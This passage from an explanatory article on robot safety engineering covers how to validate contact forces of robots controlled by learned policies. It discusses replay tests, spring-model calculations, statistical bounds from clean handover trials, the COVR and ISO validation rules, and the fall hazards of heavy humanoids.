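The random cases show whether the simulator accurately models ordinary contacts, since these determine most of the average cost. The high-cost cases cover the contacts most likely to injure someone. Training may never have produced the worst possible contact, so the developer should also search for it directly. *A Virtual Pressure and Force Sensor for Safety Evaluation* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposes a fast model that estimates peak force and pressure along a planned path before any collision happens.

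If a VLA policy controlled the robot in this test, it might move differently than it did in simulation, because its cameras would show a metal box instead of a hand. Replaying the motion avoids this problem. The developer needs a separate test, with the policy in control and a realistic dummy hand in view, to check that the robot slows down as it did in simulation.

The time to the peak helps to locate an error. Suppose the fixed hand device records 625 N after 13.1 milliseconds, instead of the predicted 548 N after 11.5. The spring model gives

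$$M_R=\frac{2FT}{\pi v}\approx 5.2\ \text{kg},\qquad K=\frac{\pi F}{2vT}\approx 75\ \text{N/mm}$$

The model's stiffness was right, but its mass was too low, perhaps because it left out the motors' rotors. Correcting the mass raises the predicted force on a clamped hand by 14%, but on a free hand by only about 1%. Increasing the stiffness instead would have raised both by 14%.

This procedure checks the policy but does not replace a formal safety test. COVR tells users to switch off every force-reducing measure that is not safety-rated, which includes a policy's learned gentleness. If the robot has no safety function that limits its energy, the user must test it at maximum speed, even if the task never requires that speed. The formal test therefore measures only what the run-time cap allows, without any reduction in force learned during training.

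### How much 360 clean trials prove

Device tests measure how hard a given contact is, but not how often a policy causes hard contacts. That takes repeated trials. ContactRL's 360 handovers without a force above its 50 N threshold are a useful example. If the true violation rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violation is (1 − p)³⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

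$$(1-p)^{360}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/360}\approx 0.8\%$$

A robot that makes 1,000 handovers a day could therefore exceed the threshold about eight times a day and still have a reasonable chance of passing this test. For large samples, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, or 50 hours at one a minute, and lowering it to 0.01% takes ten times as long. Trials alone therefore cannot rule out rare severe injuries.

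The 360 trials were also not fully independent, because 12 volunteers did 30 each. If violations depend mainly on the person, such as how they hold out a hand, the relevant sample size is closer to 12. The same calculation then gives an upper bound of 22% on the share of people with violations.

Both bounds apply only to conditions like those in the trial, with cautious adults and small objects, not to a child who grabs at the gripper. Retraining produces a new policy, so the count of clean trials restarts at zero. Testing deliberately difficult cases reveals faults sooner, but the violation rate in those tests doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

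### Policies that accept new tasks and tools

Because the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 treats only applications as collaborative, a developer has to validate each application, not the robot alone. In describing the 2018 US test-method report, ANSI likewise warns that a robot with force limiting is not safe "out of the box". Validating each application works for a robot that always places the same part with the same gripper, but a VLA policy can later receive an untested instruction and pick up a tool that was never measured.

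COVR treats each tool, workpiece and safety setting as a separate test condition. Testing ten tools against the twelve ISO body regions, in both free and clamped contact, would take 720 impacts with three repeats of each combination. Each new tool would add 72. COVR lets users focus on the most dangerous and likely contacts, but these are hard to identify when the set of tasks is open-ended.

COVR requires a new validation after any change to the robot's program because the safety settings are often part of the program. That reason for repeating validation after retraining is weaker if the energy cap runs separately from the policy and retraining cannot alter it. A developer could then map the collision forces the cap allows across the workspace, as Hartmann and colleagues recommend, and reuse those results for the next version of the policy. The new version would still need its own trials,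 because retraining can change how often the robot touches people.

New tools are harder to handle because the right energy cap depends on the tool's shape. The most defensible solution at present is to test a list of tools and have the robot either refuse any other tool or slow down enough to meet the cap for the sharpest shape. Both options give up some of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose policy attractive. ISO's test procedure also does not formally apply to consumer robots, including household robots, although developers may use its methods where they are suitable.

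### Humanoids that can fall

Cutting the power is a common way to make a robot arm safe, but it can make a two-legged robot fall over. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. The report also describes a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Humanoid makers say they know of no deaths or serious injuries caused by humanoids. That record is short because humanoids are only starting to enter workplaces. At one car-parts factory, humanoids made by the American company Agility work inside a plexiglass cage.

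A fall involves far more energy than the arm contacts on which the ISO limits are based. Suppose an 80 kg humanoid, 1.7 m tall, topples like a uniform rod hinged at its feet. After tipping 30 degrees, its top moves at 2.6 m/s with a reflected mass of 27 kg. If it hits the chest of a standing adult at that moment, the two-mass model gives a transferred energy of about 54 J, 34 times the ISO impact limit of 1.57 J. By the time the robot reaches the floor, where a child might be sitting, it has about 670 J of kinetic energy.

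The existing tests do not cover this hazard. ISO's procedure excludes falling. The commercial devices that Zimmermann and colleagues describe have upper measurement limits between 300 and 1,000 N, but the chest impact force calculated with the spring model is about 1,600 N. Run-time shields that guarantee safety by ensuring the robot can always stop also fail here, because a balancing robot has to keep moving to stay upright.

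ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that fall when they lose power, including two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled machines. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028, according to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3 (ZDNet Korea, February 2026).

Mint reports that Neura Robotics designed its 176-pound humanoid to collapse onto itself if it cannot recover its balance, and that Dexmate avoids falls by using a wheeled base that holds the heavy battery close to the floor. A developer could test a controlled collapse by cutting the robot's power beside a crash-test dummy, in many poses and while the robot is walking. The developer would record the dummy's head acceleration, neck force and chest compression whenever the robot hits it.
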